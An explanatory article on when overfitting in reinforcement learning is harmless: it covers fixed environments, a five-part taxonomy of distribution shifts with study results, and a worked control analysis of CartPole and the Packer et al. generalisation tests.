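# When overfitting is harmless in reinforcement learning: fixed environments and deployment under distribution shift

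## What overfitting means for an agent trained in one environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent interacts with an environment, which determines the states it starts in, what it observes, how the world responds to its actions, and the rewards it receives. The agent chooses each action based on what it observes, using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards.

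*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) uses small grid mazes in which an agent looks for objects that carry positive reward and avoids objects that carry negative reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward is the return. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the best possible return in any maze is 2.1, and an agent that runs out of time loses 1. Each maze is generated from a number called a random seed, and the same seed always produces the same maze.

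The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, R, p₀). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the reward for that step, and p₀ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on what came before. If the agent sees only part of the state, an observation function joins the list. The performance of a policy π in environment M is then its expected return:

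J_M(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the average is over starting states and over randomness in both the environment and the policy's choices. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Researchers often set γ to 1 when they report scores, as in the maze returns above.

J_M(π) depends only on the environment M and the policy π. As long as M stays the same, it doesn't matter to the value of J_M(π) whether the network has learned a general way of solving mazes or just one route through one maze.

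### Why researchers scored agents where they trained them

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as captioned photographs, and researchers test it on examples they held back from training. Otherwise, a large network could score well by memorizing the labels. Reinforcement learning researchers long skipped this step. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) described the field as tending to "train on the test set", and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) still called it customary to train and test in the same environments.

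Researchers had reasons for the custom of testing an agent in its training environment. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal reinforcement learning problem has no separate test stage. The agent keeps acting and learning, and its goal is to maximize cumulative reward. On that reading, the environment is the whole task, not a sample from a larger set of tasks.

Reinforcement learning data are also hard to split into training and test sets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* that a supervised learner draws examples from a fixed distribution, while a reinforcement learner's episodes depend on its current policy and change with every update. The popular benchmarks also offered little that could be held out for testing. Atari games differ so much from one another that skill at one may be of little use in another,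 so held-out games make a poor test set.

Because agents were customarily tested in the same environment they trained in, researchers seldom used regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues presume that it brought no visible benefit in that setting. One warning sign was the success of Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of moves and replays it without looking at the screen. It once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness at evaluation time, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. This defeats Brute, but the agent is still tested in the game it trained on.

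### Overfitting and harm are different quantities

A policy overfits if it has fitted particulars of its training environments in a way that lowers its performance in other environments of the same kind. Judging this requires a reference class of similar environments. Whether overfitting does any harm is a separate question, though the word can suggest both. The answer depends on the deployment distribution, meaning the environments and starting states the agent will meet in use, with their frequencies.

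Both can be written as differences of expected return. For a distribution D over environments, let J_D(π) be the average of J_M(π) over environments drawn from D. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this average to define the generalisation gap, which in the present notation is

G(π) = J_train(π) − J_ref(π)

with J_ref estimated on held-out environments from the reference class. A positive gap is the usual sign of overfitting. It is not proof, because the held-out environments may just be harder.

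Harm compares two policies in one place, where the gap compares one policy in two places:

H(π, π′) = J_use(π′) − J_use(π)

J_use is the average over the deployment distribution, and π′ is a more loosely fitted policy that the designer could have trained instead. If H is positive, the tighter fit has lowered J_use.

In a hypothetical example, one policy has memorised a single maze, earning 2.1 there and averaging −0.5 in other mazes, while a second policy earns 1.9 everywhere. The memorising policy has a large gap of 2.6 between the memorised maze and the others, regardless of where it is deployed, but the harm of choosing it over the second policy depends on where the agent will run. If the agent will run only in the memorised maze, the harm is 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2, a small benefit. If it will run in other mazes, the harm is 1.9 − (−0.5) = 2.4.

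The set of environments used to judge overfitting is partly a matter of choice. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) consider an environment whose chance events all come from a random seed. A researcher can treat it as a single random environment or as a large family of deterministic environments, one per seed. In the second case, a policy trained on a few seeds can fail on the rest. A policy that handles every seed may still fail when the physics changes, and would then count as memorisation relative to a wider set of environments that includes different physics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds other details an agent can fit, such as map layouts, traffic patterns and simulator bugs.

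A class that is too narrow can also hide a problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found almost no gap between the training and test splits of current benchmarks for models trained with reinforcement learning, and concluded that unseen test items may no longer be a sufficient check. A claim that an agent has overfitted is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class.

### When training and deployment are identical

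Suppose the deployment distribution is exactly the training distribution. Then two lines settle the question of harm:

J_use(π′) = J_train(π′) for every policy π′.

So if J_train(π) ≥ J_train(π′) for every π′, then J_use(π) ≥ J_use(π′) for every π′.

When an agent is used in the same environment it was trained in, a policy that is optimal in training is also optimal in use, so H cannot be positive whatever the alternative. A policy that falls slightly short of optimal in training falls short by the same amount in use. Kirk and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that the generalisation gap is always zero if the training and testing environments are the same. This argument does not depend on the reference class, so it holds even if the policy is hopeless in every other maze. A narrow fit therefore does no harm to an agent that balances a pole in the CartPole simulator and will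 never leave it.

The condition is strict, though. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides one step of interaction into the initial state, the observation, the executed action, the transition and the reward, and a change in any of them can break the identity between training and deployment.

The policy must stay the same as well. Many networks output probabilities over actions, and a designer can either sample from these or always take the most probable action. Someone who trains with one rule and deploys with the other has in effect deployed a different policy, even though the network is the same. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained networks both ways on unseen levels of a game called miner. Sampling scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored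 0.60, which was below the 1.17 scored by random play.

### The same generator is not the same distribution

Suppose a program generates mazes, the designer trains an agent on 200 of them, and the agent will later meet new mazes from the same program. Training and deployment share a generator but have different distributions. The training distribution is those 200 mazes with equal weight, while the deployment distribution covers every maze the program can produce. In Procgen, the suite of generated games that includes miner, the standard protocol likewise trains on 200 fixed levels and tests on the full range.

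In Irpan and Song's formulation, training maximises the average over the n sampled environments,

(1/n) · [J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + Jₙ(π)]

while the designer wants a high average over the whole family. A network can raise the sample average by storing the right moves for each level. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that agents can do this even in mazes where the sign of each object's reward was random, so that there was no general rule to learn. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, call memorisation inevitable when the random seed is fixed and the agent has enough data, because the seed is a simulator's only source of noise.

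One might expect an average over 200 mazes to be a decent estimate of the average over all of them. It is, for a policy chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues state the standard bound: if returns lie in a range of width c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over n independent episodes differs from the true expected return by at most

c · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For a success rate between 0 and 1, with 200 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10. But training chooses the policy by its results on those same episodes, so the bound no longer applies. The simplest fix is to require the bound to hold for every candidate policy at once, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the bound grows to 0.21. If the candidates are all the possible settings of a network with ten thousand 32-bit weights, it exceeds 23, which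 guarantees nothing because two success rates cannot differ by more than 1. Real networks often do much better than this worst case, but drawing training and test episodes from the same generator does not ensure that they will.

Researchers do not agree on what to call this error. Wang and colleagues separate "intrinsic" error, which comes from a finite sample of an unchanged environment, from "external" error, which comes from a shift in the environment. They classify the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, mostly as external error. Cobbe and colleagues treat their training and test levels as draws from one distribution, and the gap in performance between them as overfitting. The disagreement seems to be about whether "the distribution" means the set of training levels or the generator that produced them. Under either label, the designer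 has to find out whether the agent will face the levels it trained on or new ones.

If the agent will be deployed on the same finite set of levels it trained on, as in a video game that ships with a fixed list of levels, memorising them is fine. Overfitting also stops being a concern if every training episode uses a new level. Cobbe and colleagues trained one agent this way, on roughly two million distinct levels. Such an agent cannot overfit to any subset of levels, and its training score measures how well it handles new ones.

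### Failure to learn and deliberate specialisation

A poor score on new levels can also mean that the agent has not learned much anywhere. The gap between training and held-out scores is not enough to detect this, since a policy that acts at random tends to have a gap of zero. Keshari therefore recommends measuring the return of random play on both sets of levels. In the game heist, for example, agents averaged 4.42 on training levels after 8 million training steps, while random play earned 3.54, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction. On held-out levels, the agents earned 2.88 and random play earned 3.15. The agents' gap of 1.54 is weak evidence of overfitting because both of their scores are close to chance.

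After 25 million steps the training return had risen to 6.94, but the held-out return was still 3.00, so what the agents had learned gave no measurable benefit on new levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game, while the shorter ones used 16, so the extra steps may not explain the whole change. An agent that explores too little can also get stuck in a mediocre strategy with a low training return. In the maze study, Zhang and colleagues liken that case to underfitting.

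"Overfitting" also has another meaning in this literature. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) study networks that predict future reward and trace poor performance to high prediction error on held-out transitions (single steps of experience not used for training). This kind of overfitting hurts the agent in its own training environment, so the identity argument does not show that it is harmless.

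Deliberate specialisation is harder to separate from overfitting, because it also produces a gap in performance between environments. Irpan and Song consider simulated robots under different strengths of gravity. The best actions differ between low and high gravity, and a policy that receives only the current positions and velocities of the joints cannot determine which gravity it is in, so no such policy is optimal for both. A designer who knows the gravity at the deployment site and trains only for it trades performance under other gravities for better performance at that site.

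A useful test is whether another policy could match the training return and do better in the other environments in the class. For a memorised maze, such a policy often exists. Zhang and colleagues' agents reached the same optimal training return but differed drastically on unseen mazes, depending largely on how many mazes they had trained on, so fitting particular mazes did not improve their training return. For the low-gravity robot, there may well be no such policy, in which case reaching the highest training return requires doing worse elsewhere.

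Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting "might not always be undesirable", and compare it to human muscle memory, which is fast but fails under small changes. In their example, an experienced rider can take several months to relearn how to ride a bicycle whose handlebars steer the wrong way. The rider notices the failure and starts to relearn, which a policy with fixed weights and no memory of earlier steps cannot do.

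## Checking whether the agent will meet what it trained on

The argument that a narrow fit does no harm rests on one premise: the agent will work in exactly the environment it trained in. A designer has to check that premise first, and for this a list of what could differ is useful. Wibowo and colleagues derive one in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the joint distribution of everything that happens in one step of interaction: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. The chain rule of probability, together with the Markov property, splits this distribution into five factors:

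p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

At the first step of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states. Each later state comes from the previous step, so the starting-state distribution applies only once per episode, while the other four factors apply at every step.

Under this definition, a distribution shift is a change in at least one of the five mechanisms behind these factors, so unfamiliar data alone do not count. For example, if obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent's observations keep changing, but there is no distribution shift until the rule changes.

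### Five things that can change

A starting state includes where an episode begins and everything the reset fixes until the episode ends, such as a maze's layout or the colour of a table. A robot that always started upright in training may have to start from the ground in use. A new maze is also a new starting state, even if it comes from a familiar generator. The designer should ask whether every starting state the agent will meet in use also occurred in training, and about as often.

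Observations change when the same state produces a different reading, because of a new camera, a lower resolution or a noisier sensor. The boundaries between types of change can be unintuitive. Wibowo and colleagues count a repainted background as a change of starting state, a moved camera as a change of observation, and a light that moves during the episode as a change of dynamics. For the designer, choosing the right category matters less than recognizing that a change belongs to one of them.

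Execution here means how the trained network's output becomes a choice of action. Rounding the network's numbers to save memory (quantisation), removing some of its connections or running it on another processor can all change that choice. So can switching from sampled actions to the most probable one, which eliminated nearly all of the score in Keshari's tests. The designer should check whether the deployed program, on the deployed hardware, picks the same actions as the training program when given the same inputs.

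Identical weights do not guarantee that an agent will behave in deployment as it did in training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines language models trained with two programs, one to generate text and another to compute training updates. Both programs load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same tokens (pieces of text). The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a small rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token. The study concerns damage to training, but a designer who trains with one program and deploys with another could face a similar mismatch.

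Dynamics change when the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome, for instance because the floor is slippery or the load is heavier. A weak or noisy motor also counts as a change in dynamics, since the fault arises after the policy has chosen its action. Much of the sim-to-real gap comes from such changes. The thing to check is whether a given command will still have the effect it had in training, and even a very small difference can matter. In *Physical Atari* (2026), robots spent six hours learning to play Atari games, and the researchers then ran each policy on a second, identically built robot. Scores were measurably lower on all six games, and in Pong even a tiny mismatch in timing greatly hurt performance.

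Rewards change when the same transition earns a different score. A warehouse might train a robot for speed and then judge it by breakages. A policy with fixed weights that doesn't observe its reward will behave as before, and only its score will differ. An agent that keeps learning will start to behave differently. The designer should ask whether the people judging the deployed agent will use the measure it was trained on.

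Answering these questions requires knowledge of the deployment site, because a shift may not show up in the agent's own records. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, 70% of episodes begin on the left and the camera image is accurate. Later, only 30% begin there, but the image is mirrored. The agent's first observation is still "left" 70% of the time, although two components have changed, the starting positions and the camera image. The mirroring may become apparent once the agent moves, but it would not be apparent from a log of initial observations. The researchers treat identifying the changed component from such data as an open problem.

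### Before deployment or during it

Each of the five components can change between training and deployment, so the agent meets conditions that differ from training as soon as it is deployed. Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution generalisation. A component can also change during ongoing interaction, which is called non-stationarity. The same agent can face both.

If the only difference from training arises before deployment, the designer can test the policy once under the new conditions and the result will stay valid, but a good result on the first day may not last if conditions can change later. For each component, the designer therefore also needs to ask whether it could change after the agent has started work, and whether the agent will still be learning when it does.

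### What happened when one component changed

To compare the components, Wibowo and colleagues built a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent sees a small window around itself and can move in four directions or stay put. They trained agents with three standard algorithms. DQN estimates each action's future reward and reuses stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy using fresh experience. Training ran for 400 episodes. After episode 250, the researchers changed one component and let the agents keep learning. They did five independent runs per condition.

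The starting position moved from the bottom edge to the right edge. The observation window shifted by one cell along both axes. The researchers rounded the network outputs that the agent uses to choose its action during execution. The obstacles, which had been still, now moved one cell per step. The reward for moving changed from −0.0001 to −0.1, the reward for hitting an obstacle from −10 to −1, and the reward for reaching the target from +10 to +1.

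The table gives the average success rate over the 150 episodes after the change, with the researchers' "shift adaptation score" in brackets.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the 50 episodes before the change | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.733 |
| Starting states | 0.553 (0.449) | 0.724 (0.716) | 0.593 (0.569) |
| Observations | 0.440 (0.530) | 0.556 (0.578) | 0.756 (0.733) |
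| Execution | 0.867 (0.756) | 0.820 (0.736) | 0.807 (0.777) |
| Dynamics | 0.804 (0.837) | 0.585 (0.446) | 0.458 (0.386) |
| Rewards | 0.747 (0.657) | 0.626 (0.605) | 0.679 (0.544) |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both high success and quick recovery:

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − Δ)(1 − Z_end)]

Z_end is the success rate at the last episode. Z_final is the average after the change, moved partway towards the average before the change. H is the number of episodes available, which is 150. T is the number of episodes the agent needs to recover to a success rate of 0.90. It equals H if the agent never recovers and 0 if it doesn't need to. Δ is the rebound from the lowest point to the end.

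By this score, DQN adapted best to the changes in dynamics and rewards, A2C to the new starting positions, and PPO to the changes in observations and execution. Moving obstacles were the change that DQN handled best and PPO handled worst. Someone who tested only that change would have picked DQN, but testing only the shifted window would have led them to pick PPO. The best choice also depends on the measure, since under the execution change DQN had the highest average success but PPO had the highest adaptation score.

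Results varied widely between runs, and several differences between algorithms are small compared with that variation. The success rate is a running average over the preceding 50 episodes, so the first values after each change include earlier successes and understate the initial drop in performance. PPO was still improving at episode 250, which is why its success rate rose after the observation change, although it stayed below that of the run with no change. DQN's averages over the whole run imply that, with no change, it would have succeeded in about 99% of the last 150 episodes. The results also don't rank the components by danger, because a one-cell offset and a moving obstacle can't be compared on a common scale.

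### What "robust" can mean

Unlike the grid agents, which kept learning, many deployed policies have fixed weights. Wibowo and colleagues sorted published benchmark results for such policies by component and found the same unevenness. In Adroit, a set of simulated hand-manipulation tasks, the method PIE-G lost about 30% of its training performance under the harder colour changes and 81% under the harder camera changes, while the method SGQN lost 64% and 43%, respectively. These percentages are approximate because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs.

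Robustness to one change does not even carry over to other changes in the same component. In the driving simulator CARLA, weather, lighting and road layout all count as part of the starting state. A method called SVEA did about 8% better than its training reference under mild changes of weather and lighting, but 96% worse on new road layouts.

Anyone who claims that a policy is robust needs to specify which component changed, how and by how much, and whether it changed before or during deployment. Readers should also check which changes were not tested. None of the eleven studies that Wibowo and colleagues classified as illustrations changed the observation mechanism or the execution of the policy. Wibowo and colleagues did not choose these studies systematically, so other studies may well include such tests.

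### People and opponents who respond

Deploying a policy can change the deployment site, so the agent may meet conditions it didn't train on even if the designer found no differences beforehand. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of recommender systems, which alter both who uses a platform and how they use it. A self-driving car may likewise change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The paper models the environment as M(π), whose dynamics and rewards depend on the deployed policy π.

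This breaks the identity between training and deployment, because the identity compares all policies in one fixed environment and here each policy produces its own. Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, a and b. If the deployed policy picks a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. If the existing policy always picks b, then θ is 0, both actions pay 1/2, and no alternative looks better. But a policy that picks a a quarter of the time would earn 1/2 + ε/8 per step once deployed. The old policy is "performatively stable", meaning it is optimal in the environment it produces, but it is not the best policy to deploy.

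The environment may also take time to respond to the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments that adjust gradually, so current conditions depend on past conditions as well as on the policy. In such an environment, a check in the first week could miss most of the policy's effect. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most reinforcement learning work as ignoring the deployed policy's effect on its environment.

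Opponents have a stronger reason to respond. For a game-playing agent, the opponent's moves are part of the dynamics, so the dynamics can change even if the rules don't. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat a fixed copy of it. Training these opponents took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The same opponents lose to human amateurs, so they were exploiting particular weaknesses in KataGo, not playing better Go.

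One of these opponents tricked KataGo into passing too early. After a fixed rule blocked that trick, further training produced another opponent that beat the protected version in 95.7% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to surpass the best human players. The designer should therefore ask whether anyone would gain from finding the policy's weak spots, and whether they could practise against a copy.

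### Wear, heat and other slow drift

Slow physical change is easy to miss because the machine keeps working. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) lists three common causes: motors heat up, current reaches its limit near contact, and voltage sags under load. Each can make the same command produce a weaker, delayed or noisier movement.

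In their simulations, one policy for a task called Square succeeded 67% of the time in normal conditions and 69% under moderate heat. When moderate heat was combined with current stress and voltage stress, it never succeeded. A designer who tested each kind of stress separately could miss this failure. The policies in these tests had mostly learned by imitating demonstrations, and the simulated stress did not reproduce conditions on any particular robot. But Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) warn in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* that reinforcement learning policies trained under nominal dynamics can also fail when motors lose strength.

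Drift can happen within one run or over months. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) models both kinds, with heating steadily increasing friction or play in the joints during an episode and gear wear staying constant within it. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded the temperature of the robot's hottest motor outdoors. It reached 84 °C after 34 minutes under the manufacturer's controller, and the robot shut down, but it levelled off near 60 °C under the learned policy. A ten-minute trial would have missed the shutdown, and the comparison suggests that the amount of drift depends partly on the policy.

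When a robot's behaviour changes over months, the cause may be hard to find. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that ended a 9.7-minute dance about 1.5 metres behind its starting point, though it had drifted less with the same policy three months earlier. The researchers suspect a change in the calibration of its joints and motion sensor, but they haven't isolated the cause. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording, among other things, the intended action, the measured response, and the hardware and software configuration. With those records, a designer can at least see when the same command stops having the same effect.

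### Filling in the check

An agent might play Pong in the emulator it trained in, and a robot arm might stay in the closed factory cell where it trained. A legged robot might train in simulation and then walk outdoors.

| Component | Pong in its emulator | Arm in a fixed cell | Legged robot outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Same reset routine | Parts arrive within a known tolerance | Any terrain, any posture after a fall |
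| Observations | Same pixels | Same camera, but its mount may shift | Glare, rain, mud on the sensors |
| Execution | Same program and action rule | Same computer until an update | Onboard computer replaces the training one |
| Dynamics | Same game and computer opponent | Gripper pads wear, motors warm up | Unfamiliar ground, heat, wear, people nearby |
| Rewards | Same game score | Same test of a correct placement | Users may value more than the training reward covered |
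| Verdict | Same | Different in known ways | Unknown |

The deployment environment counts as the "same" only if all five components match those in training for as long as the agent runs and nobody adapts to the policy. The identity argument then applies, and overfitting to the environment is harmless. This conclusion holds only for that exact configuration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on small modifications of Atari games. A PPO agent scored 18 in ordinary Pong and −15 when the computer opponent stood still after returning the ball.

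"Different in known ways" means that the designer can name each change and put limits on it, such as a range of motor temperatures or camera positions. Those limits determine what to test. Some changes turn out not to matter. In Breakout, Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent scored 391 normally and 413 with all the blocks coloured red, but 4 when the paddle and ball were red. A designer can also keep the differences small. *AutoEval* (2025), a set of robot cells for testing policies around the clock, limits the force in the joints and rests the motors for 20 minutes every six hours. Its evaluations gave similar results two months apart.

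The verdict is "unknown" when the designer cannot list or limit the possible changes in at least one component, however well the others match. For the outdoor robot, the ground is the only such component. Tests can still reveal failures, but passing them shows only that the agent works in the conditions tested. An "unknown" verdict does not mean that a harmful change is likely, and estimating that probability is a separate task.

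## CartPole and other small control tasks where a narrow fit does no harm

CartPole is a small simulated task in which all five components can stay exactly the same between training and use. A pole is attached to a cart by a free hinge, and the agent tries to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right along a frictionless track. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983. Researchers commonly run it in Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments.

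Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page lists the observations, the actions and the rules for starting and ending an episode. The physical constants are in the simulator's code, and *package fehu*, an OCaml version of the task, uses the same values.

| Part of the task | Value in the current version, v1 |
|---|---|
| Observations | Cart position and velocity, pole angle θ and angular velocity θ′ |
| Actions | Push left or push right, always with 10 N |
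| Cart mass M, pole mass m | 1.0 kg, 0.1 kg |
| Half the pole's length, l | 0.5 m |
| Gravity g | 9.8 m/s² |
| Time step | 0.02 s |
| Starting state | Each of the four observations drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Failure | Pole more than 12° from vertical, or cart more than 2.4 m from the centre |
| Time limit | 500 steps, or 10 seconds |
| Reward | 1 for every step, including the last |
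| Success threshold | A return of 475 |

### Why a narrow fit costs nothing here

People usually train and evaluate a CartPole policy in the same simulator and never use it elsewhere, so the identity argument fully applies.

The agent also gets plenty of practice in the states it will need. Every episode, in both training and scoring, starts from a new random state, so unlike with the 200 mazes, there is no fixed list of starts to memorise. Few states matter, because a balanced pole stays near vertical.

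In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) measured how much of CartPole's state space agents visit during training. They divided each of the four observations into 12 bins, which gives 20,736 cells, and trained agents for 150,000 steps. On average, the agents entered between 6.5% and 6.8% of the cells, or roughly 1,400, and they had found nearly all of these within the first 50,000 steps. They spent an average of more than 100 steps in each visited cell. The agents trained with poles of several lengths, but the number of lengths made no real difference to how many cells they entered.

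Failure also does no damage. When the pole falls, the program resets it, so an agent can drop it thousands of times while learning. If a designer misjudges the fit, the only consequence is a lower score.

### How much control the pole needs

CartPole is easy to control, and this affects how to read experiments on it. The simulator computes the pole's angular acceleration θ″ from its angle, its angular velocity and the force F on the cart:

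θ″ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l θ′² sin θ)/(M + m)] / [l(4/3 − m cos² θ/(M + m))]

Near the vertical, sin θ is close to θ (in radians), cos θ is close to 1, and the term with θ′² is tiny. Even at 12° the first two approximations are off by only about 1% and 2%. This leaves a linear equation:

θ″ = (gθ − F/(M + m)) / (l(4/3 − m/(M + m)))

With CartPole's default values, θ″ ≈ 15.8θ − 1.46F for small angles, where θ is the pole's angle from vertical and F is the force on the cart. Gravity makes any lean grow, and pushing the cart in the direction of the lean moves it back under the pole.

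Suppose a controller sets the force from the lean and its rate of change, F = Kp·θ + Kd·θ′, where the gains Kp and Kd are constants. Substituting this into the linear equation gives

θ″ + [Kd/D]·θ′ + [(Kp − g(M + m))/D]·θ = 0, with D = l(4/3·(M + m) − m)

This has the form of the equation for a damped spring. The pole settles back to the vertical only if both bracketed coefficients are positive. D is positive for any masses and any length, so the conditions are

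Kp > g(M + m) and Kd > 0

At the default values, Kp must exceed 9.8 × 1.1, or about 10.8 newtons per radian. With a smaller Kp the lean keeps growing, and with Kd at zero the pole swings back and forth without settling. The length l appears only in D, so it affects how fast the pole responds but not which gains keep it stable.

Unlike in this model, the agent in the simulator cannot choose how hard to push, so it can only approximate a gentle push by alternating between left and right. A single step of pushing changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second, nearly six times the largest starting value, so the pole never comes fully to rest. Even at 12°, though, the force's effect on the pole is more than four times that of gravity.

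The simulator also updates the force only every 0.02 seconds. When the stability calculation uses the simulator's update rule, Euler's method, the lower limit on Kd rises slightly, to 0.02 · (Kp − g(M + m)). There is also an upper limit, because too strong a correction overshoots before the next update. With Kp at 20, this upper limit is about 68 for the default pole and about 34 for a pole half as long. So pole length does matter in this calculation, but only for controllers that correct very strongly.

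The limits of the track matter more. A controller that ignores the cart's position can steady the pole and still leave the cart rolling. With Kp = 20 and Kd = 5, the cart is still moving at almost 0.4 metres per second after the worst permitted start, and it runs off the track after a little over six seconds. That controller would pass the older version of the task, v0, which stops after 200 steps (four seconds), but it would fail some episodes of v1, which runs longer. Even a change of version can therefore break the assumption that training and use are the same.

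Raising Kp to 50 solves the problem, since the cart then rolls only about 1.6 metres in ten seconds. In the linear model, this second controller also keeps the pole up and the cart on the track for the full ten seconds with any pole from half to one and a half times the default length and from half to five times the default mass. It never applies more than 3 N of force.

CartPole is a fixed task, and its physics is forgiving enough that a policy fitted only to the default pole may balance many other poles. Success on altered poles is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm generalises well.

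### Altering the constants in six simulated tasks

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a task's physical constants change. It used three versions of each of six simulated tasks. In the deterministic version, D, every constant keeps its default value. In the random version, R, each reset draws new constants from ranges around the defaults. For CartPole, these ranges are 5 to 15 N for the force, 0.25 to 0.75 for the pole's half-length and 0.05 to 0.5 for its mass. The extreme version, E, draws constants from above and below those ranges. For example, a pendulum with a default length of 1 has a length of 0.75 to 1.25 in R, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E.

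The researchers trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on each version for 1,000 episodes, which gives nine combinations. An episode of CartPole counted as a success if the pole stayed up for at least 195 of 200 steps. They then condensed the nine success rates into three measures:

- **Default:** trained on D and tested on D.
- **Interpolation:** trained on R and tested on R.
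- **Extrapolation:** the geometric mean of three rates, for agents trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E.

The table gives these measures in that order, as percentages averaged over five runs, for A2C and PPO with feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps.

| Task | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 / 100 / 93.6 | 100 / 100 / 86.2 |
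| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | 100 / 99.9 / 90.3 | 0 / 31.8 / 0 |
| MountainCar (drive up a steep hill) | 79.8 / 84.1 / 89.7 | 100 / 84.1 / 90.2 |
| Acrobot (swing a jointed pendulum above a bar) | 88.5 / 72.9 / 66.6 | 87.2 / 72.8 / 64.9 |
| HalfCheetah (walk on two legs) | 85.1 / 92.0 / 40.5 | 96.6 / 95.0 / 38.5 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 15.5 / 11.0 / 1.6 | 85.5 / 39.7 / 10.4 |

The default and interpolation figures in each row come from agents with different training, so the three numbers do not show one policy meeting harder and harder conditions. On Hopper, PPO's default figure of 85.5% comes from agents trained with one robot body, while its interpolation figure of 39.7% comes from agents trained with many. The drop mainly reflects how much harder the varied task is to learn, and it is not a generalisation gap.

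Calculating the gap for agents trained only on D requires their success rate on R, which the published tables report only as part of the extrapolation measure. Packer and colleagues do state that such agents usually did significantly worse on R and even worse on E.

The geometric mean also doesn't show how much the three rates differ. It is the cube root of their product, so a single low rate pulls it down. Hopper's 10.4% could come from three rates near 10%, or from rates of 30%, 1% and 37%.

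The geometric mean is more informative for CartPole, because no rate can exceed 100%. If the mean of three rates is 93.6%, none can be below 0.936³, or 82%. The A2C agents trained only on the default pole must therefore have succeeded in at least 82% of episodes on average, even in the extreme version. The same calculation gives at least 64% for PPO. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E, but on CartPole these agents evidently did not fail. That fits the calculation above, in which one set of gains covers every length and mass in R.

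PPO scored zero on Pendulum because its agents failed to learn the task even in the environment they trained in. On MountainCar, extrapolation scores were higher than interpolation scores. The researchers attribute this to the many easy cases in the extreme version, in which a strong push moves a light car.

For someone who will only ever run the default version, only the first figure in each cell matters, in both CartPole and Hopper. If the constants change after all, a CartPole policy will probably still work, but a Hopper policy may well fail.

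### Later tests on altered cart-poles

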